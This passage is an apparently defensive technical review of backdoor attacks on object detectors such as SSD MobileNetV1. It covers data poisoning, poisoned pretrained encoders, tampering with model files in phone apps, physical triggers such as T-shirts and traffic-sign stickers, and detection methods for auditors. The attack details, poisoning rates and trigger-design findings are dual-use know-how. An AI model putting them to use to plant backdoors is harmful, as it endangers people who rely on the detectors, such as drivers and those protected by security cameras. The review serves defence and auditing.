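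Combining separate removal and generation patterns reduces the number of patterns the detector has to learn. Across the five kinds of attack that Lu and colleagues define, a detector with K classes has K² − K + 4 possible targets, or 6,324 for COCO's 80 classes. The detector has to learn only 2(K + 1) patterns, or 162 for COCO, and how to combine them. The generator repeats a 30 × 30 pixel pattern across the whole image, changing no pixel by more than 5% of the brightness range. Every region contains the pattern, so SSD's limited view of distant parts of the image would not weaken this attack.

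The attacker needs complete control of training, during which the program alters half of each batch. They also need digital access to the images when the detector is in use, because the pattern has to cover the whole frame, so a sticker in front of the camera is not enough. Someone who can alter the video feed could also replace it, but a guard watching the feed would find a faint pattern harder to notice.

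In the revised version, Lu, Shan and colleagues (2025) report these success rates:

| Effect | Faster R-CNN, VOC | YOLOv3, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all objects | 97.5% | 99.9% | 97.1% | 96.5% |
| Remove one chosen class | 86.2% | 97.5% | 54.1% | 54.7% |
| Change the class of all objects | 97.8% | 95.6% | 98.9% | 79.6% |
| Change one chosen class to another | 80.6% | 52.2% | 58.0% | 31.4% |
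| Add false objects | 88.8% | 50.7% | 98.1% | 49.0% |

The attack is much better at disrupting everything than at making a precise change, especially on COCO. Even the 80.6% reported for changing one chosen class to another on VOC may be too favourable, because the 2025 version of the paper describes it as an average over all pairs of classes, while the 2024 version reports the same figure for a test limited to five traffic-related classes.

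The two versions also report different losses of clean accuracy from the backdoor. In the 2024 version, Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO fell from 56.1% to 40.6% and DETR's from 58.1% to 35.9%, both at an IoU of 0.5. In the 2025 version, which averaged mAP over ten IoU thresholds, the losses were 2.7 and 3.2 points. But the clean Faster R-CNN in the 2025 comparison scored 31.9%, about five points less than the clean Faster R-CNNs of Dunnett and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues. The backdoored model's 29.2% is about eight points below those baselines. A supplier who also provides the clean model for comparison can hide a loss of accuracy by providing a weak one.

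### Poisoned pretrained components

A team that trains its own detector usually starts from weights that someone else trained. Many users download a trained encoder, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, because developers often train encoders on large collections of unannotated images, which is expensive. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied a poisoned encoder in *SSL-OTA*.

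The attacker builds a working detector around a clean encoder and trains the detector to label people with a trigger as dogs. They then take out the encoder, which now responds to the trigger, and publish it. The victim builds a new detector on this encoder and trains all its layers on their own data. In the experiments, the attacker also had to get mislabeled, poisoned images into that data, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but needed no access to the victim's training code or the rest of the dataset.

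| Detector and dataset | Success with poisoned data only | Success with poisoned data and encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC 2007 | 72.6% | 86.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| Mask R-CNN, COCO | 70.5% | 71.6% |

On VOC, the poisoned encoder let the attacker poison much less data. The combined attack reached 74.8% with 0.1% of the data poisoned, slightly more than poisoned data alone achieved at 0.5%. On COCO, the encoder made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues report no result for a poisoned encoder followed by training on clean data, so their experiments do not show that a poisoned encoder is dangerous on its own.

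The traffic-sign experiment in *BadNets* is better evidence for that danger, since part of its backdoor survived retraining on clean Swedish signs. But the victim in that experiment retrained only the last layers. People who fine-tune SSD MobileNetV1 often start from a complete detector, as lan2720 did for the hand detector, and may train all of its layers or only some. It is unknown how much of a backdoor in this model would survive in either case.

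### Changes to the finished model file

Small detectors often run on phones, where the model is a file inside an app. An attacker can copy the file, change it and try to get the changed version onto a victim's device, for example by repackaging the app or intercepting a download. This requires neither the training data nor the developer's cooperation.

*DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) leaves the original network unchanged and adds a very small second network alongside it to detect the trigger. When the second network detects the trigger, a switch replaces the model's normal output with one the attacker chose in advance. The added network has about 31,000 parameters, less than half a percent of the size of SSD MobileNetV1. In five image classifiers, the addition lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points and added less than two milliseconds of processing time per image.

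To test the added network on real scenes, Li and colleagues asked 30 people to take photos with and without trigger objects. The network recognised an alert icon on a phone screen in 89.3% of the photos that contained it, a face mask in 73.2% and a handwritten letter T in 58.1%. The "success rate of 93.5%" in the paper's abstract is the accuracy for the alert icon over photos with and without the icon, so this figure overstates how often the trigger worked.

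Li and colleagues then tried to modify the models in 116 Android apps from Google Play and succeeded in 54. Judging by the app descriptions, at least five of these contained detectors: three object-detection demos, a robot-detection demo and a traffic-sign detector. But success meant only that the app ran normally with the changed model. For the traffic-sign app, they also showed the backdoored model labelling a stop sign with a trigger sticker as a no-stopping sign, but they did not measure how often this happened. A fixed output is also better suited to removing all detections from a scene than to relabelling an object, because the object's position changes from frame to frame.

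*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (Wei, Fan et al., 2025) searched 38,387 apps and extracted 89 models from 66 of them. Most of the models were fine-tuned versions of MobileNet V1 or V2, and 31 were object detectors. The study does not list the detectors' architectures, so it is unclear how many were SSD MobileNetV1.

Wei and colleagues rebuilt a trainable copy of a model from its file, retrained it on poisoned images they collected themselves, and converted it back, which changes the weights but not the structure. They did this for 11 models, all image classifiers. On average, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images barely changed, rounding to 91.2% both before and after. Their trigger is a faint pattern computed separately for each image, and they tested it digitally, so an attacker using it this way would need access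 to the image inside the device.

They write that the technique extends "seamlessly" to detectors, but they did not test this. Retraining a detector would require new images with bounding boxes, and the attacker would face the same difficulties with disappearance and double labels as anyone else who poisons a detector's data. In both Android studies, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, and neither reports finding a model that someone else had tampered with.

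### What to ask a supplier

A buyer should first ask who trained the model, on which data and from which starting weights, and who has converted or retrained it since. Li and colleagues also advise app developers to check that pretrained models come from a trusted source. For SSD MobileNetV1, the answer should include the exact checkpoint, since "trained on COCO" describes many files.

The buyer should next ask for a checksum of the file at each of these steps. It should come through a different channel from the model, because an attacker who can replace the file on a download page can often replace the checksum beside it. A matching checksum rules out both kinds of file tampering after the checksum was computed, but not before.

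Converting a model for phones changes its checksum, so the original's checksum can't verify the converted file. This affects most models on phones. Of the 89 that Wei and colleagues extracted, 80 were in TensorFlow's mobile format. A supplier should also provide the original file and the exact conversion settings, so that the buyer can repeat the conversion and compare the two versions on the same images.

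An app can also check the model's digital signature each time the app starts. Of the 62 apps that resisted the attack in the DeepPayload study, 34 did so by refusing to run after repackaging, which was the only deliberate protection that worked. Both Android studies recommend encrypting the model file. Encryption makes tampering harder for outsiders but does not protect against the supplier. It can also prevent the buyer from examining the weights, so the buyer should ask for an unencrypted copy for testing.

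If a trainer might be dishonest, it is most useful to request a training record complete enough for someone else to repeat the run. It should include the images, annotations, starting weights, configuration, random seeds and all the code. The dataset alone is not enough, because a program like the one in *AnywhereDoor* alters images during training and leaves the stored ones clean. A reviewer should check the code for extra loss terms, a second network trained alongside the detector, and any step that changes images or annotations beyond ordinary cropping and flipping.

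The supplier could still provide a clean training record that does not belong to the delivered model. Repeating the training on graphics cards rarely produces identical weights, so a small difference does not show whether the record is the right one, and a backdoored model may match the retrained one on every ordinary test. But SSD MobileNetV1 is small enough for many buyers to retrain, and a buyer who has checked the data, code and starting weights can use the retrained model instead of the delivered one.

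## Triggers on real objects in front of a camera

Most of the success rates so far come from triggers that researchers pasted into test images, where they are always sharp and face the viewer. A real sticker or T-shirt looks smaller at a distance, tilts, folds, and changes colour in the shade. In camera trials, results have ranged from almost perfect success to almost complete failure. Much of the difference seems to come from the trigger's size and from whether the attacker trained the detector on photographs of the real trigger or on pasted copies.

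### How distance shrinks a trigger

At distance d, a camera with a horizontal field of view θ captures a strip of the scene that is 2·d·tan(θ/2) wide. SSD MobileNetV1 squeezes this strip into 300 pixels. An object of width W facing the camera therefore has a width in the network's input of

w = 300 · W / (2 · d · tan(θ/2))

A phone camera typically has a field of view of about 70°, so it sees a strip 1.4 m wide for every metre of distance. Squeezing the usual 16:9 frame into a square also makes everything 1.8 times as tall relative to its width. The table shows the resulting width and height in pixels.

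| Distance | Post-it note (7.6 cm) | T-shirt logo (25 cm) | Traffic sign (60 cm) | Person (0.5 × 1.7 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 5 × 10 | 18 × 32 | 43 × 76 | 36 × 216 |
| 5 m | 3 × 6 | 11 × 19 | 26 × 46 | 21 × 130 |
| 10 m | 2 × 3 | 5 × 10 | 13 × 23 | 11 × 65 |
| 20 m | 1 × 1 | 3 × 5 | 6 × 11 | 5 × 32 |

At 10 m, the Post-it covers about six pixels, and the sign is so small that SSD MobileNetV1 will often miss it with or without a trigger. At 5 m, the detector is more likely to find the sign, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.36 seconds. A small sticker is therefore a poor trigger for this model when the camera has a wide-angle lens. A lens with a 20° field of view makes every distance in the table about four times as long, and cropping the frame before resizing has a similar effect. The range at which a trigger could work therefore depends on the installed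 camera's lens and cropping.

Resizing can also make a distant trigger flicker. In a frame 3,840 pixels wide, a Post-it at 20 m is about 10 pixels wide. Simple linear interpolation shrinks the frame to 300 pixels wide by sampling it once every 12.8 pixels, so the note can appear in one resized frame and be missing from the next.

### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) used a much larger trigger, a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, bought online for about $3.50. They filmed three volunteers in this shirt and in black and yellow versions of it, then annotated everyone in the frames except the person in blue. They added 502 of these frames to the VOC training photos, for a poisoning rate of about 3%. They later added another 50 taken in poor light or from further away.

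The backdoored detectors were tested on videos from an iPhone 11. The people wearing the shirts in these videos did not appear in the training images. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector failed to find the wearer.

| Setting | Distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 1–2 m | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Corridor, partly backlit | up to 5 m | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% |
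| Camera moving around the wearer | up to 1 m | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Outdoors | up to 7 m | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Car park entrance | up to 8 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Crowded basketball court | 1–10 m | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |

In two more videos from a crowded canteen, where the bystanders did not know about the experiment, all three detectors missed the wearer in every frame. The wearer was within 4 m of the camera and almost facing it.

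These results are strong, but the evidence is limited. The 11,800 frames amount to little more than three minutes of video at 60 frames per second, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The wearers also walked towards or away from the camera, so a 100% rate for "1–10 m" does not show how many frames came from near 10 m. The success rates probably leave out frames in which the bear was hidden. Ma and colleagues write that the detectors still found wearers who had turned around, yet they report 100% for CenterNet in a video where the wearer turns a full circle.

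The tables also give no miss rate for a clean detector on the same videos. One video is a partial control because it shows the wearer walking away with the bear out of sight. A backdoored detector missed the wearer in only 5 of that video's 661 frames, so the blue fabric alone did not hide anyone.

Distance and light did matter before the researchers added the last 50 photos. Adding them raised the share of frames in which YOLOv3 missed the wearer from 85.9% to 97.9% on average, and from 58.2% to 100% in one of the basketball court videos. An attacker who knows where the camera will hang can therefore strengthen a weak backdoor with a few dozen well-chosen photos. A tester who tried a suspected trigger only in good light at 2 m would not have noticed that the two versions performed differently outdoors.

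When the researchers retrained the backdoored CenterNet to recognise elephants and stop signs as well, the backdoor's average success rate fell from 99.0% to 78.5%. The rate stayed at 100% in the four videos shot within 2 m, but fell to between 53% and 95% in the others, where the trigger was smaller in the image.

With the same poisoned photos, Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in only 14.3% of frames on average, although the rate reached 89.2% and 80.8% in two of the car park videos. Ma and colleagues explain that the first stage of Faster R-CNN trains on a random sample of background boxes, which rarely includes the unannotated wearer. They then assumed an attacker who controls the training. This attacker forces the network to give the wearer the same features as a plain grey block and marks the boxes over the wearer as background. The average miss rate rose to 94.0%, and clean mAP barely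 changed.

None of the four detectors is an SSD. If the explanation for Faster R-CNN is right, SSD MobileNetV1 should be easier to poison this way, because its hard negative mining selects the boxes over the wearer rather than leaving their selection to chance. Its low resolution is not a big obstacle, because the bear at 7 m would be about as many pixels wide in SSD's input as it was at 10 m in the YOLO detectors' 416-pixel-wide input. This makes the T-shirt the most worrying physical trigger for this model, but nobody has published a test of it on SSD.

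Ma and colleagues published a wider evaluation in 2025 that relates the attack to poisoned datasets as well as dishonest contractors and adds tests with other shirts. It reports the same success rates on the same 19 videos, so it is not an independent replication.

### Stickers on traffic signs

In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) put triggers on objects and filmed them with a moving camera. They filmed traffic signs with a phone on a car's dashboard, at 30 to 80 km/h and from 10 to 60 m away, and cars from a drone flying 20 m above them. Their 44 videos contain over 32,000 frames, some in sunlight and some in shade. The triggers were Post-it notes and flower stickers on or beside the signs, and two kinds of printed stickers on the car roofs.

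In videos on their project page, Doan and colleagues show the detector misclassifying stop, give-way and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles. They also show it failing to detect stop and give-way signs. Ma and colleagues, in their comparison of earlier attacks, list these tests as covering both single-shot and two-stage detectors.

Doan and colleagues found that backdoors trained on pasted triggers often failed on real ones. Their remedy, Morph, divides a training image into a grid and fills the empty squares with extra objects that carry a photographed trigger, so the detector learns from stickers with real shadows and colours. The attacker needs a collection of such photographs and also scenes with enough empty space, which is easier to find on a road than in COCO's crowded photos.

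In *BadDet+*, Dunnett and colleagues tested four detectors on the photographed signs from this project. They had trained the detectors on other traffic-sign images, with a small blue square as the trigger. The table compares how many signs disappeared when the test trigger was a square pasted into the image and when it was a real square in the photograph.

| Detector | Deleted boxes: pasted | Deleted boxes: photographed | Morph: pasted | Morph: photographed | Penalty: pasted | Penalty: photographed |
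|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59.0% | 14.5% | 13.2% | 15.2% | 93.8% | 59.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.2% | 0.5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 94.9% | 62.0% |
| DINO | 94.4% | 70.3% | 64.3% | 54.9% | 97.8% | 85.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 65.1% | 35.5% | 54.4% | 50.7% | 93.0% | 65.6% |

On FCOS, poisoned data alone hid only about 15% of the photographed signs, while an attacker who also added the training penalty hid about 60%. Even with the penalty, the attack's success rate was 13 to 34 percentage points lower with real triggers than with pasted ones. Morph's success rate fell much less, as its design would suggest, but it hardly worked on FCOS and Faster R-CNN even with pasted squares. It worked better on DINO and YOLOv5, but was easy to notice there because clean mAP fell from 59.3% to 41.4% on DINO and from 60.9% to 45.6% on YOLOv5.

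Dunnett and colleagues adapted Doan and colleagues' Morph attack to hide every kind of sign, so the adapted version's low rates do not refute the original results. The pasted and photographed tests also used different images of different signs, which may explain part of the drop. Ordinary misses probably explain little of the 15%, at least if FCOS finds these signs about as easily as Faster R-CNN, which missed only 0.5% of them after the same poisoning.

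The photographed signs also cast doubt on an earlier claim by Luo and colleagues that their attack with zero-size boxes is effective in the physical world. Ma and colleagues object that the only evidence was a selection of video frames. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack, it hid 15.4% of the photographed signs from FCOS and 0.5% from Faster R-CNN, one of the detectors in the original paper. The attack may work better on other objects or with larger stickers, but a few successful frames can't show how often it works.

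Attacks that change a sign's class carried over to real triggers better than attacks that hide the sign, even when the attacker did not control training. After *BadDet*-style poisoning, YOLOv5 labeled 82.1% of the photographed signs as the target class and 21.8% as their original class, so it replaced the label of at least 60% of them, and DINO did so for at least 57%. Faster R-CNN labeled 94.1% of the signs as the target class but also kept the original label for 99.0%, and FCOS kept it for 81.2%. A car's software would usually receive both labels from those two detectors.

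The penalty reduced the double labels less on photographed signs than on signs with pasted triggers. FCOS still predicted the original class for 44.4% of the photographed signs, compared with 6.8% of the signs with a pasted square. On YOLOv5, the attack was weaker with the penalty than with poisoned data alone, as it had been with pasted triggers.

Other colours may work better than the blue square. When Dunnett and colleagues pasted triggers in other colours at random positions, the penalty hid between 93% and 96% of signs from FCOS, compared with 83.7% for blue. They did not photograph the other colours, so it is unclear whether these would also outperform blue in front of a camera.

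None of the four detectors is an SSD. The 15% figure for FCOS can't be used to predict the result for SSD MobileNetV1, because the two models select background boxes differently and a trigger a tenth as wide as the sign would often shrink to two or three pixels in SSD's input.

The T-shirt and blue square attacks had very different results when the attacker only poisoned the data, even though both leave the triggered object without an annotation. The T-shirt covers much of the person, while the square's width was at most a tenth of the sign's shorter side. The T-shirt attackers also trained on video of the real shirt, filmed with the same kind of camera as in the test, and had to hide only one class. The poor transfer of small pasted stickers is therefore not a good reason for an auditor to dismiss physical backdoors.

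### Training for changes in size and angle

Attackers who can't film the trigger in many situations can vary it artificially. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* attributes low success in front of a camera mainly to using a fixed trigger size in training. It therefore scales the trigger with the annotated box, so that more distant people get smaller triggers. To prepare the detector for rain or poor light, it also searches for the disturbances that weaken the backdoor most and trains on those. This second step requires the attacker to control the training.

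Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in backdoors that flood or blank the output. In a camera trial scored over 100 frames, fixed patterns became significantly less successful as the angle and distance changed. The researchers then used an image generator to edit slightly different versions of a natural object, such as a basketball, into the training photos, which saves the attacker from photographing the object in hundreds of scenes. A real basketball could then activate the backdoor.

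*DETOUR* uses a mug as the trigger and varies how it appears in training. The attacker, who controls the training, photographs the mug from many sides and pastes these views into training images at random positions and sizes. The detector was DETR, with 640 × 640 pixel input. The paper compares this method with training on a patch that is always in the top-left corner. The table shows success rates for a trigger 50 pixels wide, averaged over positions across the whole image.

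| Effect | Patch trained in one corner | Mug trained in many views and positions |
|---|---|---|
| Change the class of all objects to "person" | 4.5% | 82.6% |
| Generate an object of the target class | 27.4% | 99.6% |
| Make objects disappear (two variants) | 16.2% and 9.7% | 90.6% and 99.4% |

When the trigger was 70 pixels wide, the four rates for the mug were between 78.5% and 98.6%. Varying the position gives a large gain.

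*DETOUR* presents the attack as practical for deployed cameras, but these experiments paste photographs of the mug into COCO images. They test changes in viewpoint, position and, to a limited extent, size, but not shadows, motion blur, or a hand covering part of the mug. The trigger's size also implies that the mug is very close to the camera. A mug 10 cm wide spans 50 pixels of a 640-pixel-wide image only when it is about 0.9 m from a camera with a 70° field of view. At 5 m it would be 9 pixels wide, and about 4 in SSD MobileNetV1's input.

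The effect across the whole image may also depend on DETR, whose transformer lets every part of the image influence every other part. A mug in one corner can therefore change the class of a dog in the opposite corner. SSD MobileNetV1 detects small objects mainly from its finest feature map, where each position uses a more limited area of the image, so the mug would have to be near any small object it is meant to affect.

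*Physical Backdoor* (Yin, 2024) describes an attack on detectors for thermal cameras that uses an object's temperature as part of the trigger. Its success rate reached 98.38% in tests at a traffic intersection and in a car park. A guard watching ordinary video would have no reason to notice the trigger, but the attack has no obvious use against an SSD MobileNetV1 trained on colour images.

### Relations between objects as triggers

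A trigger can be a relationship between objects rather than a particular object. CIS-BA (2025) uses the spatial relation between two objects, and *Phantom* uses the way objects interact in a scene. Neither needs a special sticker, so searching the training images for a repeated patch would not find the trigger. Poor light also matters less, as long as the detector still recognises the objects.

*Phantom* combines this trigger with an attack on non-maximum suppression (NMS). It reports wrong classes, misplaced boxes, and objects that appear or disappear, and describes the attack as effective on various detectors and in physical environments. In general, a backdoor that produces a slightly misplaced box with very high confidence can make NMS delete the correct one. In SSD MobileNetV1, the correct box would still be among the 1,917 candidates, but the user would never see it.

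Triggers based on the spatial relation between objects still depend on the camera's viewpoint. Two people standing 3 m apart can overlap in the image when one is behind the other, while a camera on the opposite wall may show a gap between them. If the attacker defines the relation by positions in the image, they have to know roughly where the camera will be, or accept that the same scene will activate the backdoor in one camera and not in another.

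### When the trigger appears by accident

A natural trigger is easy to carry past a guard, but the attacker can't control who else carries it. Anyone can buy a bear T-shirt, for example. If a camera sees 5,000 people a day and one in 10,000 is wearing the trigger shirt, the detector will miss an innocent person about once every two days.

Similar objects can activate the backdoor too. In their 2025 evaluation, Ma and colleagues bought three other blue T-shirts with different pictures. The backdoored detector missed the wearers in 0.42%, 14.5% and 0% of frames. Shirts with the same bear in other colours did not cause this problem, even in colours absent from the training images. The researchers attribute this to the annotated black and yellow shirts in the poisoned set, which trained the detector not to respond to the bear alone. They expect that adding annotated blue shirts with other pictures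 would also remove most of the 14.5%. An attacker can therefore make accidental activation rarer by taking and annotating more photos.

Whether setting off the backdoor by accident exposes the attacker depends on what the detector does and who is watching. When the detector misses a person, it raises no alarm and logs nothing, so an operator would notice only by comparing the output with the video. A phantom truck or a stop sign reported as a speed limit sign is easier to spot. The T-shirt backdoor does leave one odd pattern. The detector finds the wearer from behind but loses them when they turn to face the camera, which an ordinary detector would not normally do consistently.

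If the relation is common, a relation trigger can occur by accident as easily as the combinations of ordinary objects in *ODSCAN*. A high success rate for such an attack therefore means little without the false trigger rate.

*FIGhost* (2025) points out that a physical trigger, such as a sticker on a sign, affects every target once it is in place, so the attacker can't choose when to attack. Every car with the backdoored detector would keep misreading the same sign, and a company that collects errors by location could trace them to that sign. To let the attacker control the timing, *FIGhost* proposes fluorescent ink, and it cites earlier work that projects a laser point from a distance. Both methods reduce the risk of accidental activation, but somebody has to light the sign at the moment of the attack.

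## Finding triggered images in the training set and in use

In most attacks, the trigger appears both in the training set and in the images the detector receives in use, so a defender can look for it in either place. Searching the training set requires the images and annotations but not a trained model, and the search can run overnight. Testing images in use requires only the detector and the incoming frames, but the test must keep up with the camera.

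### Checking annotations with a second detector

Most poisoned annotations contradict the image, so a detector that the attacker has not influenced should disagree with them. *ObjectLab* (Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller, 2023) uses such disagreements to rank images for human review. Its program runs a detector on every image. An image gets a low score if a detection with confidence above 0.95 has no matching annotation or contradicts the annotated class, or if an annotated box fits badly. Reviewers start with the lowest scores.

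The program is meant to find honest mistakes. Among the 100 lowest-scoring images in COCO, 71 had errors when the program used a strong detector, and 57 when it used Faster R-CNN. But in a subset of 2,171 COCO images, 251 had errors, and only about a third of these were among the 251 lowest-scoring images. Finding a third of the altered images would be enough to reveal an attack that altered a thousand, because a reviewer can see from a few dozen examples what they have in common. It would not be enough to clean the dataset, since hundreds of altered images would remain and the T-shirt attack in *TransCAB* needed only 20.

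ObjectLab can miss poisoned images because of how it trains its detectors. It splits the dataset into five parts and scores each part with a detector trained on the other four, so that no detector scores an image it has memorised. If poisoned images are spread across the dataset, however, all five detectors can learn the backdoor. They will then miss the person with the trigger, matching the false annotation, and the image will get a good score. A defender should use a second detector trained on different data.

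Ordinary labeling errors also make an attacker's changes harder to find. Tkachenko and colleagues estimate that about 5% of COCO images lack a box for some object and that 0.7% have an object with the wrong class, or about 5,900 and 830 images in a training set of 118,000. If an attacker deleted boxes in 1% of the images, only one in six images with a missing box would come from the attack. If the attacker changed classes in 1% of the images instead, more than half of the images with a wrong class would be the attacker's work. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) shows missing, misplaced and misclassified boxes from four datasets, so such errors are not limited to COCO.

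ObjectLab does not penalise an annotated box where the detector finds nothing, so it would miss the boxes that a generation attack adds for people who aren't there. Tkachenko and colleagues had not seen such boxes in ordinary datasets. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) describes a method that looks for invented labels as well as missing and wrong ones. *ClipGrader* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which relates images to text, to judge whether a box and its class are correct. It works with little labelled data, so a defender could check that data by hand.

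### Looking for the trigger itself

In clean-label poisoning the annotations are correct, so a defender has to search for the trigger itself rather than for mismatches between annotations and images. A trigger in a fixed place can be very simple to find. Suppose an attacker puts a half-transparent chessboard in the top-left corner of 30% of the images. When that corner is averaged over the whole dataset, the white squares will be about 38 grey levels brighter than the black ones (0.3 × 0.5 × 255). In an average of several thousand clean photos, neighbouring patches should differ by only a level or two.

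The same method works for triggers in the corners of objects, but the defender should take the boxes from the second detector, because the attacker may have deleted the annotated ones. The method fails if the attacker places the triggers at random.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Confident detections without an annotation | Deleted boxes, including those of people in a trigger T-shirt | Changed classes, invented objects, and patches with correct annotations |
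| Detections that contradict the annotated class | Changed classes | Deleted boxes, invented objects, and patches with correct annotations |
| Annotations without a matching detection | Invented objects and boxes of zero size | Deleted boxes, changed classes, and patches with correct annotations |
| Search for a repeated patch | Pasted triggers, whatever the annotations | Natural objects, combinations of objects, and faint noise over the whole image |

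The second detector should also run on each image at the network's input size, in case resizing reveals a hidden scene. None of these checks can find a trigger that a dishonest contractor adds in memory during training.

### A patch detector for military images

*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) presents an automatic search for patches whose appearance and position are unknown. The team, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, first tested how much of a threat poisoning is to military detectors, using 1,456 images they had collected of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They put a colourful patch in the top-left corner of some training images and labelled every object in those images a military truck, as in *BadDet*'s global misclassification attack.

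The table gives the range of results for nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found.

| Detector | Images poisoned | Attack success rate | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75% |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 94.9% |
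| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |

Even these modest success rates overstate the attack's effect. In many cases, the detectors mistook objects for military trucks as frequently in clean images as in triggered ones. They had probably learned from the false labels to classify many vehicles as trucks, rather than to associate the patch with trucks. An ordinary test on correctly labelled images would reveal this problem.

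Liezenga and colleagues conclude that poisoning attacks on object detectors are still underdeveloped, but their experiment is too narrow to support this. They tested global misclassification, which was generally among the weaker attacks in *BadDet*, and their dataset is so small that 30% poisoning means fewer than 440 images. Other attacks have worked by poisoning less than 0.2% of a much larger dataset.

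The researchers then tested methods for finding the poisoned images. Four come from factory inspection, where a program learns what a normal product looks like and flags scratches or dents. A fifth, PAD, locates patches that differ from their surroundings and needs no clean images for comparison. They tested each image twice, once clean and once with a 25 × 25 pixel patch at a random position.

AutoDetect uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photos reconstructs ordinary scenes well but artificial patches badly. AutoDetect shrinks each image to 320 × 320 pixels, measures the reconstruction error at every pixel, and averages it over every possible 25 × 25 pixel square. It flags the image if the highest average is unusually high compared with the errors in a set of clean images.

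The table shows the ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a method ranks a random triggered image above a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | COCO | Military vehicles | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
| PAD | 0.633 | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM (factory inspection) | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.555 |

The other three inspection methods, CFA, EfficientAD and PatchCore, scored about 0.5 on COCO. Photos of one kind of screw are nearly identical, so a defect stands out, but COCO photos vary widely. Some methods were also impractical. PatchCore needed more than 100 GB of memory, even though it is meant to store only a small selection of image features.

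AutoDetect needs a small set of clean images from the defender's own field. For military vehicles, 99 were enough, and a person can check that many in an hour. The autoencoder can be trained on other images, since one trained on COCO did as well on military vehicles as one trained on the vehicle images.

AutoDetect's main weakness is small patches. With squares of 25 pixels, the ROC-AUC on COCO fell from 0.965 for a 25-pixel patch to 0.802 for a 20-pixel patch and 0.527 for a 15-pixel one. Smaller squares helped with smaller patches, but the best setting reached only 0.632 for a 10-pixel patch. The results of Liezenga and colleagues suggest that such small patches do enough harm to matter, although they question this themselves. Their most successful attack on YOLOv10 at 30% poisoning used the 10-pixel patch. The generation attack in *BadDet* also worked with a 9-pixel trigger, which in a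 500 × 375 photo would shrink to about 6 × 8 pixels at AutoDetect's resolution.

The patch's pattern also affects how easily the method finds it. A chessboard was the easiest to find, and a picture of a banana with a white border was the hardest. Liezenga and colleagues do not expect the method to work on triggers that are not patches, so it would probably miss a T-shirt used as a trigger.

AutoDetect is accurate enough to be useful for patches it can detect. It classified 95% of the images correctly on VOC. If it made errors equally often on clean and poisoned images, then in a dataset of 100,000 images with 1,000 poisoned, it would flag 950 poisoned images and 4,950 clean ones. A reviewer looking at 20 flagged images would see the same patch about three times.

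### Blending other objects into each box

Once the detector is in use, the defender can watch how it responds to altered copies of a frame. STRIP, a test for image classifiers, blends the suspect image with other images. A photo of a cat may get a different label when a truck shows through it, while a photo with a trigger tends to keep the attacker's label. STRIP measures this with entropy:

H = −Σ p · log p

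The sum is over the classes, and p is each class's probability. Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when several classes share it. With two classes and natural logarithms, probabilities of 98% and 2% give 0.10, while 50% and 50% give 0.69. An unusually low average entropy over many blended copies suggests a trigger.

Chan and colleagues adapted STRIP to Faster R-CNN by averaging the entropy over all predicted boxes. When they set the threshold so that 5% of clean images raised an alarm, the test missed at least 30% of triggered images for each of the four *BadDet* attacks. Averaging is a likely reason, because if only one of ten boxes behaves abnormally, it shifts the average by a tenth of its own deviation. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that many defences designed for classifiers work worse or fail on detectors.

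Their own test, Detector Cleanse, examines each box separately. The defender first cuts 100 pieces from annotated objects in clean images. These images don't have to come from the detector's training set, and pieces from COCO worked about as well as pieces from VOC. The defender then runs the detector on the frame and blends each piece separately into each predicted box. The program averages the entropy of the class probabilities over each box's 100 altered versions. If the average for any box lies outside the interval from m − Δ to m + Δ, the program flags the frame and reports that box as the trigger's location.

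Here m is the typical entropy for clean objects, which Chan and colleagues set at 0.51, and Δ is about twice the standard deviation. The interval needs both a lower and an upper limit because the attacks change the entropy in opposite directions. In a generation or misclassification attack, the trigger greatly raises the box's probability of being "person". The blended pieces do little to change that, so the entropy stays low. In a disappearance attack, the trigger counteracts the features of a real person. It lowers the highest class probability without giving another class a high one, which spreads the probabilities more evenly and raises the entropy.

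Chan and colleagues tested 500 clean and 500 triggered VOC images on Faster R-CNN:

| Attack | Δ | Accuracy | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.25 | 87.5% | 2.7% | 9.8% |
| Generation | 0.35 | 91.3% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Regional misclassification | 0.25 | 85.0% | 4.9% | 10.1% |
| Regional misclassification | 0.35 | 90.2% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| Disappearance | 0.25 | 83.5% | 6.3% | 10.2% |
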